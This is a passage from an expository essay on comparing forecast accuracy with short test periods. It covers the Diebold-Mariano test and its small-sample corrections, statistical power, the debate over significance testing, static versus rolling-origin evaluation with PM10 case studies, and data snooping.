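where $L$ is the loss the forecaster has chosen, such as the squared error. A negative $d_t$ means that Model A did better in that month. The average over the $n$ test months, $\bar{d}$, is the gap between the two models' scores, for example A's MSE minus B's.

If the differentials are independent from one month to the next and have a standard deviation of $s$, the standard error of their average is $s/\sqrt{n}$. Two equally accurate models will rarely end up more than two standard errors apart. Diebold and Mariano extended this check in 1995 to differentials that are correlated over time. Their statistic is

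$$\text{DM} = \frac{\bar{d}}{\sqrt{\hat{\omega}^2/n}} \qquad \hat{\omega}^2 = \hat{\gamma}_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat{\gamma}_j \qquad \hat{\gamma}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=j+1}^{n}(d_t-\bar{d})(d_{t-j}-\bar{d})$$

$\hat{\gamma}_0$ is the variance of the differentials, and $\hat{\gamma}_j$ is their covariance with the differentials $j$ months earlier. For forecasts one month ahead, only $\hat{\gamma}_0$ remains. With many test months and two equally accurate models, the statistic roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so it falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe the test as essentially a robust t-statistic and attribute its quick success to this simplicity and the wide range of losses it can handle.

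### The warehouse again

In the warehouse example, A misses by 5 pallets in each of eleven months and by 10 in the closure month, while B misses by 10 in each of the eleven months and by 1 in the closure month. We assume the forecasts are made one month ahead. The table shows A's loss minus B's.

| Loss | Each ordinary month | Closure month | Average | DM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | −75 | 99 | −60.5 | −4.4 |
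| Absolute error | −5 | 9 | −3.8 | −3.4 |
| Percentage error (points) | −5 | 450 | 32.9 | 0.9 |

B's MAPE is 33 points lower than A's, but the test statistic is only 0.9, and two equally accurate models would produce a gap of at least 0.9 standard errors more than a third of the time. B's lead comes from one month, and a lead like that can't be significant, however large it is, because a single huge differential raises the standard error as fast as it raises the average. If the models tie in the other eleven months, the statistic is 1.04 whether they differ by 4 points or 4,000 in the remaining month. Here A does better over the other eleven months, which lowers the statistic slightly.

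The statistic of −4.4 overstates the evidence for A's lead in squared error. I gave each model its own fixed miss in all eleven ordinary months, so the differentials hardly vary. Without the closure they wouldn't vary at all, and the statistic would be infinite after eleven months. Real errors differ from month to month. If A and B had independent normal errors with true RMSEs of 5.6 and 9.6, the same as their scores in the example, the monthly differential in squared error would have a standard deviation of about 137. The standard error over twelve months would be about 40, so A's expected lead of 60.5 would be only 1.5 standard errors.

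A test year without bad months can even make the worse model appear significantly better. If Model C in the earlier example has a bad month once in twelve on average, D is better by RMSE in the long run. In a year without one, though, C beats D by the same margin every month, which gives an infinite test statistic in favor of C. Bauer (2025), in *Evaluating Financial Tail Risk Forecasts*, found a less extreme version of this problem in simulated forecasts of rare financial losses. For the most extreme losses, only a tiny fraction of days help show which model is better, and with up to two years of daily data the test significantly favored the worse model often enough to matter.

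### Forecasts made more than one month ahead

Forecasts made several months ahead have correlated errors because they miss some of the same news. At h = 3, the forecaster predicts June in March, without the news of April, May and June, and July in April, without the news of May, June and July. If something unexpected in May shifts sales for good, both forecasts miss it. June's error also shares some news with August's, but none with September's, which the forecaster predicts in June. So errors at h = 3 correlate with those one and two months away. In general, errors at horizon $h$ correlate up to lag $h-1$, which is why the sum in $\hat{\omega}^2$ stops there.

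In a random walk forecast twelve months ahead, neighboring errors share eleven of their twelve monthly changes and have a correlation of 0.92. The cutoff at $h-1$ assumes the best possible forecasts. Shin and Schor (2026) note in *ForeComp*, a paper on software for these tests, that the correlation can last longer when a model is misspecified or has poorly estimated parameters.

In short tests the original statistic finds too many differences. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed two changes. They multiply the statistic by a correction factor:

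$$\text{DM}^* = \text{DM}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}}$$

They then compare the result with a t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, which raises the 5% threshold for twelve months from 1.96 to 2.20. For one-month-ahead forecasts the factor is 0.96, so the warehouse statistics become −4.2 for squared error and 0.87 for percentage error. With twelve test months, the factor falls to 0.79 at a horizon of h = 3 and 0.54 at h = 6.

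At h = 12 it is exactly zero. The expression under the root is $(12 + 1 - 24 + 11)/12$. A little algebra turns it into $(n-h)(n-h+1)/n^2$, which is zero whenever the horizon equals the number of test months. The variance estimate fails at the same point. With twelve months and h = 12, the sum includes every available covariance, and it collapses to

$$\hat{\omega}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{t=1}^{n}(d_t-\bar{d})\right)^2 = 0$$

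because deviations from an average always add up to zero. The corrected statistic is therefore zero times a number divided by zero.

So a single forecast path for a whole year, made from one origin, can't be used for this test. All twelve errors depend on what happened after the same December, which makes the path closer to one observation than to twelve. The test also assumes that the expected differential is the same in every month, which is unlikely when the horizon lengthens from one month to twelve. Most software will still return a number if h is set to 1, but that treats the twelve overlapping errors as separate pieces of evidence.

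Even when the horizon is shorter than the test period, the variance estimate can be negative, in which case the test statistic can't be calculated. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, simulated how often this happens. With forecasts six steps ahead and uncorrelated errors, the estimate was negative in 42% of tests with 8 forecasts, 22% with 16, 9% with 32 and 2% with 64. In another simulation, modelled on a published study of euro-area inflation with 21 forecasts made twelve quarters ahead, about a third of the estimates were negative.

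Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero, which makes any gap between the models statistically significant. In the simulations with 8 forecasts six steps ahead, the test found a difference between equally accurate forecasts 47% of the time under that rule, instead of the intended 10%. For forecasts more than one step ahead, Harvey and colleagues recommend a test by Coroneo and Iacone, which estimates the variance from the slowest cycles in the differentials and can't produce a negative value. But with twelve months this test has only four degrees of freedom, which raises the 5% threshold to 2.78. For one-step forecasts they still prefer the 1997 correction, which kept the false alarm rate close to the intended one even with 8 forecasts.

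Even with 40 test periods, the result can depend on which test is used. Shin and Schor compared the US Survey of Professional Forecasters' estimates of current-quarter output growth with a no-change forecast over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. The original test gave a statistic of 2.79 and the corrected one 2.76, both significant at the 5% level. Four tests that allow for uncertainty in the variance estimate found no significant difference. In Shin and Schor's simulations of 75 forecasts made twelve steps ahead, the original test found a difference between equally accurate forecasters 16% of the time, and the corrected one 11%, instead of the intended 5%.

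### How large a lead has to be

Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, asked how long a test must be before a given improvement is significant. For each test length from 10 to 160 periods, Ashley simulated up to a million pairs of error series. Both series in a pair had a true mean of zero and the same true variance, so neither model was better. Ashley divided the first series' sample variance by the second's and recorded the ratio that only 5% of the pairs exceeded. A real comparison must exceed that ratio to be significant at the 5% level.

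Ashley's simulations varied the correlation between the two models' errors in the same period and the serial correlation, which is the correlation between a model's error in one period and its error in the next. Each was set to 0, 0.5 or 0.9. The table gives the critical ratios without serial correlation, and I have added the percentage by which the better model's RMSE has to be lower.

| Test periods | Ratio, independent errors | RMSE lead needed | Ratio, errors correlated at 0.9 | RMSE lead needed |
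|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.18 | 44% | 1.69 | 23% |
| 20 | 2.16 | 32% | 1.41 | 16% |
| 40 | 1.70 | 23% | 1.27 | 11% |
| 80 | 1.45 | 17% | 1.18 | 8% |
| 160 | 1.29 | 12% | 1.12 | 6% |

Real leads are often smaller than this. In the Chongqing chickenpox study, SARIMA's RMSE over twelve months was 4% lower than the hybrid model's, which is far too small a lead to tell the two apart. The neural network's RMSE was 20% lower than SARIMA's, a variance ratio of 1.58, and 24% lower than the hybrid's, a ratio of 1.71. For twelve months, the critical ratio is about 1.6 if the models' errors have a correlation of 0.9, and 2.8 if they are independent. At a correlation of 0.9, the network's lead over SARIMA falls just short and its lead over the hybrid just passes, but allowing for the overlap within a forecast path would raise the critical ratio. If the errors are independent, neither lead is close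 to passing.

The thresholds also assume that the forecaster chose the challenger in advance, for example a new model to test against the existing one. If the forecaster instead sets up the ratio to favor whichever model won, the chance of a false alarm doubles to 10%. Comparing more than two models raises that chance further and requires other tests.

Shared errors help because they cancel. If an unexpected strike wrecks both models' forecasts for May, it raises both variances and barely moves the ratio. For normal errors with a correlation of $\rho$ between the models, the logarithm of the variance ratio has a standard deviation of roughly

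$$2\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho^2}{n}}$$

At a correlation of 0.9 this is 56% smaller than for independent errors. At 0.5 it is only 13% smaller, so the correlation has to be high to make much difference. At a correlation of 0.5, Ashley's ratios are 2.77 for 10 periods and 1.25 for 160.

Serial correlation has the opposite effect, because each error partly repeats the one before it. When both error series have a serial correlation of 0.9 and are otherwise independent, the critical ratio for 160 periods is 2.12, almost the same as the 2.16 for 20 periods without serial correlation. With a more typical serial correlation of 0.5, 160 periods are equivalent to roughly 95 without it.

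Ashley also tried errors with fat tails. These raise the critical ratio for 10 periods from 3.18 to 4.50 when the models' errors are independent, but make almost no difference when the errors correlate at 0.9.

Ashley concludes that a 20% reduction in MSE typically needs more than 100 observations to be significant, and that far fewer than 40 are unlikely to be enough for any test. *Non-nested Model Selection/Validation* reports that earlier studies had typically held out 5 to 20 periods. Ashley uses percentages a little loosely, calling an MSE ratio of 1.45 a "45% reduction" when the better model's MSE is only 31% lower. A true 20% reduction is a ratio of 1.25. By the approximation above, detecting it takes about 220 months if the errors are independent, 160 if they are correlated at 0.5, and just over 40 if they are correlated at 0.9.

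At those lengths, an observed 20% lead is just significant. But a model that really is 20% better will show a smaller lead about half the time, and the test will then miss the improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, a forecaster would need about 500 test months if the errors are independent, 370 if their correlation is 0.5, and 95 (about eight years) if it is 0.9.

Harvey and colleagues simulated forecasts with independent normal errors and compared them using a statistical test with a 10% false-alarm rate. With 8 one-step forecasts, the test detected the better model 71% of the time when the other model's error variance was twelve times as large. With 16 forecasts, it did so 82% of the time when the variance was seven times as large. With 64 forecasts, it did so 70% of the time when the variance was twice as large.

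### Three results on real data

Shin and Schor reproduced an earlier evaluation of the Survey of Professional Forecasters over about 90 quarters. For the current quarter, the survey's RMSE was 19% lower than that of an autoregression, a model that predicts growth from its own past values, with a p-value of 0.02. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the forecasts are equally accurate. One quarter ahead, the survey's RMSE was 7.5% lower with a p-value of 0.44, so about 22 years of forecasts weren't enough to distinguish a gap of that size from chance.

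Ashley's first example compares forecasts of growth in US stock prices over 96 quarters. A small time-series model had an MSE 8% lower than a constant-growth forecast (p = 0.22) and 16% lower than a no-change forecast (p = 0.06). The errors of the model and the naive forecasts had a correlation of 0.83, for which Ashley's simulation gives a critical MSE ratio of 1.21. A 16% reduction is a ratio of 1.19, so it falls just short of significance at the 5% level by both the simulation and the test.

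The second example is probably weaker than the first, although it looks much stronger. Two models forecast US wheat consumption over 16 quarters, one using Kansas City wheat prices and the other Chicago prices. The Kansas City model had a 19% lower MSE. Its errors correlated at 0.99 with the other model's, which brought the critical ratio down to 1.14, and a bootstrap test, which resamples the observed errors, put the significance level between 0.3% and 3%. But both models had made an enormous error in the third quarter of 1996. When Ashley dropped that quarter, the Kansas City model's lead fell to 15%, the critical ratio rose to 1.26, and the bootstrap range became 3% to 14%. High correlation between models' errors usually helps, but here much of it came from a single quarter that both models got wrong.

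### Not shown is not the same as no difference

With so few months, most comparisons will not be significant, which means only that chance could have produced the gap. One model may still be better, since a twelve-month test would usually find no significant difference even if the true improvement were 20%.

Researchers can mistake a nonsignificant difference for evidence of no difference even when they know the test lacked power. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) compared two neural-network ensembles with the naive forecast of the S&P 500 index over 966 trading days. The ensembles had slightly higher RMSEs, but the differences weren't significant. The paper correctly explains that the test lacked the power to show a meaningful difference. In the next sentence, it concludes that the ensembles add no forecasting value beyond the naive forecast,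 then partly qualifies this by adding that no value was detectable with 966 observations.

Agyekum and Obese (2026), in *Forecasting in the Fog*, tested whether models forecast US inflation less accurately when they have only the economic data available at the time, without later revisions. They had between 204 and 208 monthly forecasts at each of three horizons. The differences in accuracy were small, and nearly all were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The small size of the differences is reassuring, but the p-values add little, because a large p-value can come from a tiny difference measured precisely or a big one measured imprecisely.

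A confidence interval separates these cases. For one-month-ahead forecasts over twelve months, the 95% interval is the average differential plus or minus 2.20 standard errors, using the 1997 correction. In the warehouse example, A's average miss is between 1.3 and 6.4 pallets smaller than B's. For MAPE, the interval runs from A being 50 points better to B being 116 points better. That is too wide to show which model is better or that they are about equal, so the p-value of about 0.4 is not evidence of a tie.

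An interval can also support the claim that two models are about equally good. Suppose a firm doesn't care about a difference of less than half a pallet a month. If the interval runs from −0.2 to 0.3 pallets, the firm can pick the cheaper model. If it runs from −6 to 9, the firm can't conclude that the models are equivalent, even though this interval also includes zero. The interval uses the same standard error as the test, so it has the same weaknesses, and the identical misses make A's interval too narrow as well.

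### Should forecasters test at all?

In *Significance Tests Harm Progress in Forecasting*, Armstrong (2007) objects to these tests partly because researchers and readers misinterpret them, and partly because journals are biased against papers without significant results. Armstrong also argues that even a correct, well-understood test contributes nothing, and recommends reporting the size of the effect with an interval, repeating the study, and combining the results of many studies.

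The main example is a re-analysis of the M3 competition by Koning, Franses, Hibon and Stekler. The original M3 report had concluded that averaging the forecasts of three methods improved accuracy, because the combination's error was 4.7% lower than that of the typical one of the three. Koning and colleagues tested the combination and found its superiority unproven. Armstrong replied that they had tested the wrong claim, which was that the combination beat all three methods. He argued that a forecaster who doesn't know in advance which method is best needs to know only whether the combination beats the typical one. He listed 30 earlier comparisons in which combining forecasts reduced the error by 12.5% on average and never increased it. Several used fewer than a dozen forecasts. One from 1960 used six, and a significance test might have led readers to dismiss it.

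I think Armstrong is right about the null hypothesis, but the unbroken record is weaker evidence than it looks. When the combination is a simple average, its MAE, MAPE or MSE mathematically can't be worse than the average of its components' scores, even if the components are bad methods. The size of the gain is an empirical question, and so is whether the combination beats the best component, which is roughly what the re-analysis tested.

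Significant results can also mislead. Two error measures can rank models more similarly than chance would predict and still put different models first. The re-analysis found "significant agreement" between the rankings from different error measures, and Armstrong worried that readers would conclude that the choice of measure hardly matters.

In a note accompanying the abstract in Decision Science News' *Should you test for statistical significance?*, Armstrong went further and wrote that the tests "should never be used". Two years earlier, he had accepted them in some limited situations. The journal printed commentaries by Keith Ord, Paul Goodwin and Herman Stekler, who had worked on the re-analysis. According to Armstrong's reply, *Statistical Significance Tests are Unnecessary Even When Properly Done and Properly Interpreted* (2007), all three agreed that researchers often misuse the tests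 and that readers misunderstand them, but two rejected the claim that a properly done test is unnecessary.

That disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because checking whether a 95% interval excludes zero is the same calculation as testing for significance at the 5% level. Armstrong's advice removes only the label "significant" or "not significant", which I'd be happy to lose. Dropping the standard error would be a mistake, because it shows that B's 33-point lead in MAPE, though large, is almost no evidence that B is the better model.

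Costantini and Kunst, in *On the usefulness of the Diebold-Mariano test*, object to using the test to choose a model. Many researchers keep a simple benchmark unless a more complex rival is significantly better. Costantini and Kunst point out that two different models are almost never exactly equally accurate, so the null hypothesis is implausible from the start, yet this rule keeps the benchmark whenever the evidence is inconclusive. Comparing errors on held-out data already penalizes needless complexity, and the test adds a second penalty. They illustrate this with AIC, a common criterion that weighs fit against the number of parameters and wrongly prefers the larger model about 14% of the time in large samples. Requiring an independent 5% test to agree would reduce that to 0.7%. In practice the two checks are correlated, so the extra bias toward the simpler model is less than this example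 implies.

Their simulations only partly support the argument. In the first set, the complex model contained the simple one as a special case. In a series of 100 values, the forecaster compared the two on 48 one-step forecasts and used the winner to predict the last value. Requiring a statistically significant win made that prediction worse in almost every setting, except where the simple model was true. In the second set, neither model contained the other and both were wrong. The significance test improved the predictions in 34 of 48 settings with 100 values and in 25 with 200, mostly because the model it favored happened to be better. In the third set, which used data from a more complicated process, the test helped about as often as it hurt.

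So the test favors the benchmark, which helps when there is good reason to prefer the benchmark. A forecaster who needs a number next month and can run either model at the same cost has no reason to require significance. The model with the lower score is the better guess, even if only slightly, unless other evidence favors the simple model. Such evidence often exists, because naive forecasts are hard to beat. A company that would need a year to replace its system, or a researcher who wants to convince others that a new method is better, needs stronger evidence than a slightly lower score.

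Diebold objects to the way people use the test for a different reason. In his retrospective, *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, he explains that he and Mariano meant it for comparing forecasts, not models. The test suits a hospital that buys forecasts from two consultants and has only those forecasts and the outcomes to work with. Someone who has the models can compare them on the whole series, using a criterion such as AIC, instead of relying on the last twelve months. Diebold calls such comparisons simpler and more compelling. Hansen and Timmermann reply that the test would have been far less successful if it applied only to judgmental forecasts, such as those from surveys, because there are so few of them.

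I find Diebold's advice persuasive for comparing two small classical models on ten years of monthly data, since 120 months carry much more information than 12. The advice is harder to follow with a neural network, because nobody knows how large the penalty for complexity should be, or with a pretrained model, whose training data may include the series. Comparisons involving these models still depend on held-out months.

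## One block of test months or many forecast origins

Twelve forecast errors are rarely enough to tell which of two models is better, and few forecasters can wait years for more. They can get more errors from the same series by moving the forecast origin and forecasting again, or they can keep a single block of test months and train on all the others. The choice matters because the model with the lower error can differ between the two tests.

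### The case for one recent block

In a static split, the forecaster cuts the series once, fits each model once, and scores the forecasts for the last months. Moving the forecast origin requires more decisions. Tashman (2000), in *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy*, examined several of them, including whether to re-estimate a model's coefficients at each origin or only feed it the new data, and whether to keep old data in the training set.

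A single block of test months also leaves more data for training. Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, note that more test months give more information about accuracy, while more training months give better estimates of a model's parameters and probably better forecasts. Holding out the last 12 months of a 60-month series leaves 48 for training. If the test starts after month 36 instead, a seasonal model has only three observations of each calendar month for its first forecast.

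The last block of a series is often the part most like the period the forecaster cares about. A static split also matches the practice of a firm that fits its model every December and uses it unchanged all year.

Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, found some support for the single block. They used the first 70% of each of 62 real series to estimate a model's RMSE in eleven ways, then compared the estimates with the RMSE on the remaining 30%. The most accurate method on average was to pick ten origins at random and test the model on the data just after each one. A single block at the end came second, ahead of the designs that moved the origin steadily forward. But these were half-hourly, hourly and daily series, mostly with thousands of values, so one block held hundreds of errors. On simulated series of 200 values, which are closer in length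 to monthly data, the single block generally did worse than cross-validation, in which parts of the whole series take turns as the test set, and it came last in one of the three simulated setups.

### Moving the origin step by step

A rolling-origin test on 60 months might start with 36 months of training data and go like this:

1. Fit every model on months 1 to 36 and forecast months 37 to 48.
2. Record the errors by horizon, from h = 1 for month 37 to h = 12 for month 48.
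3. Move the origin to month 37, refit the models, and forecast months 38 to 49.
4. Repeat until the origin is month 59 and only month 60 remains. Origins after month 48 have less than a year ahead of them, so they give only the shorter horizons.
5. Average the errors at each horizon.

The refit in step 3 can use an expanding window (months 1 to 37) or a fixed-length window (months 2 to 37). The expanding window uses all the data, so its estimates are steadier. The fixed-length window drops old months, which helps if the series used to behave differently, but the model never learns from more than 36 months. Economists call the expanding window "recursive" and the fixed-length one "rolling", but a "rolling" test in a paper may also be one where only the forecast origin moves forward.

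If the series has $T$ months and the first training window has $R$, the number of forecasts at horizon $h$ is

$$T - R - h + 1$$

With 60 months of data and a first training window of 36, moving the forecast origin forward one month at a time gives 24 forecasts one month ahead (h = 1) and 13 forecasts twelve months ahead (h = 12). The table also shows how many independent forecasts would estimate the mean squared error as precisely as the twelve-month-ahead forecasts do, if the series is a random walk with normal steps.

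| First training window | Forecasts at h = 1 | Forecasts at h = 12 | Independent forecasts the h = 12 set is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 months | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| 36 months | 24 | 13 | 2.1 |
| 24 months | 36 | 25 | 3.5 |

Thirteen forecasts provide only about as much information as two independent ones because the errors of neighboring forecasts come mostly from the same unexpected events. So 60 months of data provide very little evidence of how well a model forecasts a year ahead, whichever test the forecaster uses.

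Using many forecast origins does help at short horizons. Cerqueira and colleagues repeat Tashman's advice to use several test periods, because the result from a single origin depends on whatever was unusual about that origin. If December was unusually high, for example, a naive forecast starting there is too high all year. Moving the origin also helps separate the effect of the month from the effect of the horizon. In the test above, the models forecast month 50 twelve times, once at each horizon, so if they all do badly at h = 1 as well as at h = 12, the month was probably unusual.

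With several errors at each horizon, a forecaster can also choose one model for next month and another for next year. *Sliding simulation* proposes choosing the method separately for each horizon by its accuracy on unseen data, and reports that this beat the best M-competition method by a large margin on 111 of the competition's series.

### A reversal at one station

In *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting*, García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón (2026) compared both tests on daily measurements of PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometers across, from a monitoring station in Elche, Spain. They forecast one to seven days ahead with the naive forecast, SARIMA and XGBoost, a machine-learning method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. Their main measure was the skill score against the naive forecast.

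In the static split, XGBoost was trained on 2017 to 2022 and tested on 325 days of 2023. It beat the naive forecast at all seven horizons, with skill between 0.23 and 0.30. In the rolling-origin test, the forecast origin moved through 2020 to 2023 in 47 monthly steps, and the new data were added to XGBoost's training set each time. XGBoost's average skill at one day ahead was −0.19, and it was no better than the naive forecast in 34 of the 47 months. Its average skill was slightly negative at three days ahead, near zero at two and four, and positive from five days on. SARIMA had positive skill and beat XGBoost at every horizon, with skill from 0.03 at one day ahead to 0.20 at six.

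García Crespi and colleagues conclude that static splits can overstate a model's usefulness and change the ranking. That may well be true, but their comparison can't show it because the two tests scored different periods. The static test covered only 2023, while three quarters of the rolling-origin test came from 2020 to 2022, when XGBoost also had less training data. Scoring the rolling-origin forecasts on 2023 alone would have separated the effect of the period from the effect of the method. The paper reports a static result only for XGBoost, so the reversal is between XGBoost and the naive forecast, and SARIMA's rank under the static split is unknown.

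Another possible problem is that the pseudocode in their appendix trains the models on data up to the day before the origin but gives the naive forecast the value on the origin itself. If the real code does the same, the naive forecast has one more day of data than the models. In a made-up series where each day's value has a correlation of 0.7 with the previous day's and no other pattern, the best possible model has a skill of 0.08 at one day ahead if it gets the same data as the naive forecast, and −0.13 if it gets a day less. At seven days ahead, its skill is 0.26 either way. XGBoost similarly did worse than the naive forecast at one day ahead and better at the longer horizons.

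### The same days under both tests

Monahan and da Silva (2026), in *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*, started from the Elche result and removed its main weakness. They used the same three kinds of model on daily PM10 from 425 European stations and 365 US monitors. In the static split they fitted each model once, and in the rolling-origin test they refitted it every month. They scored both tests on the last two years of each series, forecasting one to seven days ahead from the start of each month, so each station had about 24 forecasts per horizon.

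They counted the selected model as changed if the two tests had different winners on at least four of the seven horizons. That happened at 35.3% of the European stations and 31.5% of the US ones. To judge whether these rates were high, they also changed minor details within each test, moving the end of the training data by one or three months in the static split and the refitting date by 15 days in the rolling-origin test. The table gives the European results. Its pairs column shows how often two models swapped places in the ranking, converted from the study's score.

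| What changed | Pairs that swapped, 3 models | Winner changed, 3 models | Winner changed, 9 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static split to rolling origin | 40% | 35.3% | 60.2% |
| End of static training data | 4% | 0.8% | 27.2% |
| Refitting date, same days scored | 12% | 4.9% | 22.8% |
| Refitting date, different days scored | 36% | not reported | 85.9% |

The last row came from an early version of the experiment, in which moving the refitting date also changed the days that Monahan and da Silva scored. With three models, this reordered the ranking almost as much as switching from one test to the other, and with nine it changed the winner far more often. Two random draws from nine models would differ 89% of the time, so the winner on one set of days was a poor predictor of the winner on another. Most of the effect disappeared once they scored the same days each time.

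Which days are in the test can decide the winner more often than the choice between a static split and a rolling origin. For a forecaster with a short test, this matters more than the headline result. It also makes the Elche reversal harder to interpret, because the test days and the evaluation scheme changed at the same time.

In Monahan and da Silva's own tests on data from the Elche station, the same model won under both tests at every horizon. They also re-ran the original rolling-origin comparison on a more complete version of the data, where XGBoost's one-day-ahead skill was +0.13. With a stricter filter that left gaps like those in the original data, it fell to −0.15, but SARIMA still didn't dominate. Among the variations they tried, the choice of refitting date accounted for 88.5% of the variance in XGBoost's and SARIMA's one-day-ahead skill.

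Even when the winner changes, the loss of accuracy may be small. The models differed significantly in accuracy at only 83 of the 425 European stations, and the rankings moved less there than at the other 342. At many stations, the competing models were probably about equally good. How often the winner changes also depends on the stations. When Monahan and da Silva fixed the procedure and ran it once on stations they hadn't yet analyzed, the winner changed at 20.3% of 271 background stations and 23.1% of 520 traffic and industrial ones.

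The cause of the swaps is less clear. The number of test days can't explain them, because the tests scored the same days. Refitting is the obvious candidate, but moving the end of the static training data by up to three months hardly changed the winner, so it would be surprising if monthly refitting changed it at a third of stations. The original static fit also stopped a median of 637 days before the European tests began, but extending the training data up to the test only reduced the share of swapped pairs from 40% to 39%. Something else in the static setup may have played a part, such as the age of the values each forecast started from.

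All of this evidence comes from daily data and horizons of up to a week. Monthly series have stronger seasonality and far fewer values, and an extra month of training data changes a fit on 36 months more than a fit on several years of daily data. The percentages probably don't carry over to monthly sales, but the winning model should be at least as likely to change when the test is as short and the models are as close in accuracy.

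### What more origins can't add

Moving the origin doesn't create new months. The 60-month test in the earlier example has 24 forecasts at h = 1 instead of 12 because it covers 24 calendar months, and the extra 12 came out of the training data. Those extra months can change the result. Model C lost to Model D on RMSE because of one bad month in twelve. It would win by 9.5 to 10 if the extra year had no bad month, and lose again if it had one.

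Across all twelve horizons, the same test produces 222 errors. The extra errors at longer horizons add less evidence than their number suggests, because all 222 come from the same 24 months.

Using many forecast origins doesn't remove the effect of chance if they all fall in one calm period. In the US unemployment data, a rolling-origin test from May 2010 to December 2019 would have had 116 origins but no recession, and would have ended four months before unemployment jumped in April 2020.

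Early origins can also understate how well complex models will perform in use. A neural network trained on 36 months may be less accurate than a seasonal naive forecast, yet more accurate with the 60 months it will have in use. Comparing errors by origin helps detect this, because a model that needs more data should improve relative to the others as the origin moves forward. With only 24 origins, though, that trend is hard to distinguish from chance.

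Refitting also takes time. This hardly matters for small models. Monahan and da Silva's run on the 365 US monitors took less than two hours on a laptop. A neural network that takes an hour to train would need a full day for 24 origins, and more if the forecaster tunes it again at each one. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) suggests that frequent refitting is often unnecessary. It tested ten models that each learn from many series at once, using three large collections of daily and weekly data. Retraining them less often left their forecasts at least as stable from one origin to the next, and an earlier study by Zanotti found that it didn't harm accuracy. But a model fitted on a single series of 36 months has more to gain from each new year of data than these models, which had thousands of series to learn from.

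A forecaster can keep the rolling origin but refit only once a year, so that the model gets each new month's value but keeps its old coefficients between refits. The best schedule for the test is the one the forecaster will use afterwards. A firm that refits every December learns little from a test with monthly refits, as does a firm that refits every month from a static split.

### Whole series or held-out months

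Both designs set some months aside, whereas Diebold prefers to compare models on the whole series with a criterion such as AIC. In their reply, *Comment*, Hansen and Timmermann quote his objection that held-out comparisons "waste data by splitting samples".

Inoue and Kilian (2002), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, had already made a similar case for testing whether one variable helps to predict another. They argue that a held-out test uses less information and so may miss a relationship that shows up in the whole sample, though researchers often distrust such relationships. They also argue that held-out data do not protect against searching through many models, because a researcher who sees a poor result can change the model and test it again on months that are no longer unseen. If the thresholds for significance allow for the search, both kinds of test are equally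 reliable in large samples, and the whole-sample test is often better at finding relationships that exist.

Hansen and Timmermann reply that held-out tests are still harder to fool. Suppose $k$ useless predictors enter a regression whose errors have a variance of 1, and the predictors are uncorrelated and scaled so that $X'X$ is the identity matrix. Let $\varepsilon$ be the errors in the data used for fitting and $\eta$ the errors in a new sample with the same predictor values. The sum of squared errors then falls, relative to a model without the predictors, by

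$$r_{\text{in}} = \varepsilon'XX'\varepsilon \qquad r_{\text{out}} = -\varepsilon'XX'\varepsilon + 2\,\eta'XX'\varepsilon$$

The term $\varepsilon'XX'\varepsilon$ averages $k$, and the last term averages zero. So the useless predictors seem to reduce the error by $k$ on the data used to fit them, but increase it by $k$ on new data. This difference of $2k$ is the reason for the penalty in AIC.

Hansen and Timmermann then simulated a researcher who has 50 observations, tries every combination of four predictors from a pool of useless ones, and keeps the best. On the data used for fitting, a single model beat the true model by a "significant" margin 5% of the time, and the best model from a pool of 25 predictors did so more than 70% of the time. On new data, the researcher had to try all 4,845 combinations from a pool of 20 to have a 5% chance of beating the true model by the same margin.

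This only partly answers Inoue and Kilian. Hansen and Timmermann acknowledge that their argument is weaker if the held-out test compensates larger models for their complexity, as some tests do. Their new sample was also as long as the one used for fitting, so the simulation doesn't show how much protection a twelve-month test set gives. A researcher can also search over split dates as well as models.

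The two sides are also partly answering different questions. Inoue and Kilian ask whether a relationship exists, and say that choosing the better forecasting model is a different problem. Clark and McCracken explain that the problems differ because a larger model can be the true one and still forecast worse than a smaller model, since a limited sample gives poor estimates of its extra parameters. An economist who wants to know whether advertising affects sales should use the whole series. A shop forecasting next month's sales from 60 months of data needs to know whether the model with advertising forecasts better when fitted on about that many months. A rolling-origin test measures this directly, though noisily. AIC estimates much the same thing from the whole series, but relies on the relationship staying stable.

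Hansen and Timmermann note that forecasts from successive origins can show when a method worked and when it failed, whereas a whole-sample criterion gives one number for the entire period. This advantage matters when the relationship being modelled changes, and it doesn't depend on the size of the sample. If an advertising model beat the naive forecast at nearly every origin until month 48 and lost at nearly every one after that, its average could still look good, but the shop should be wary of using it for month 61.

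Hansen and Timmermann recommend reporting a model's results on both the held-out months and the rest of the series. A good score on the held-out months is more likely to be luck if the model fits the rest of the series poorly. A forecaster with twelve test months and 108 training months can check this with almost no extra work.

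## Picking a winner by searching over models and splits

If a forecaster compares ten models on the same test months and reports the lowest RMSE, that number will, on average, underestimate the chosen model's error on new data. Each score reflects both accuracy and luck, and picking the lowest favors models that were lucky. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, compares this to a newsletter scam. A con artist tells half of a mailing list that the stock market will rise and the other half that it will fall, then repeats the process with only the people who got the correct prediction. If the list starts with 4,096 names, after twelve rounds one person has received twelve correct predictions in a row, even though the con artist can't predict the market.

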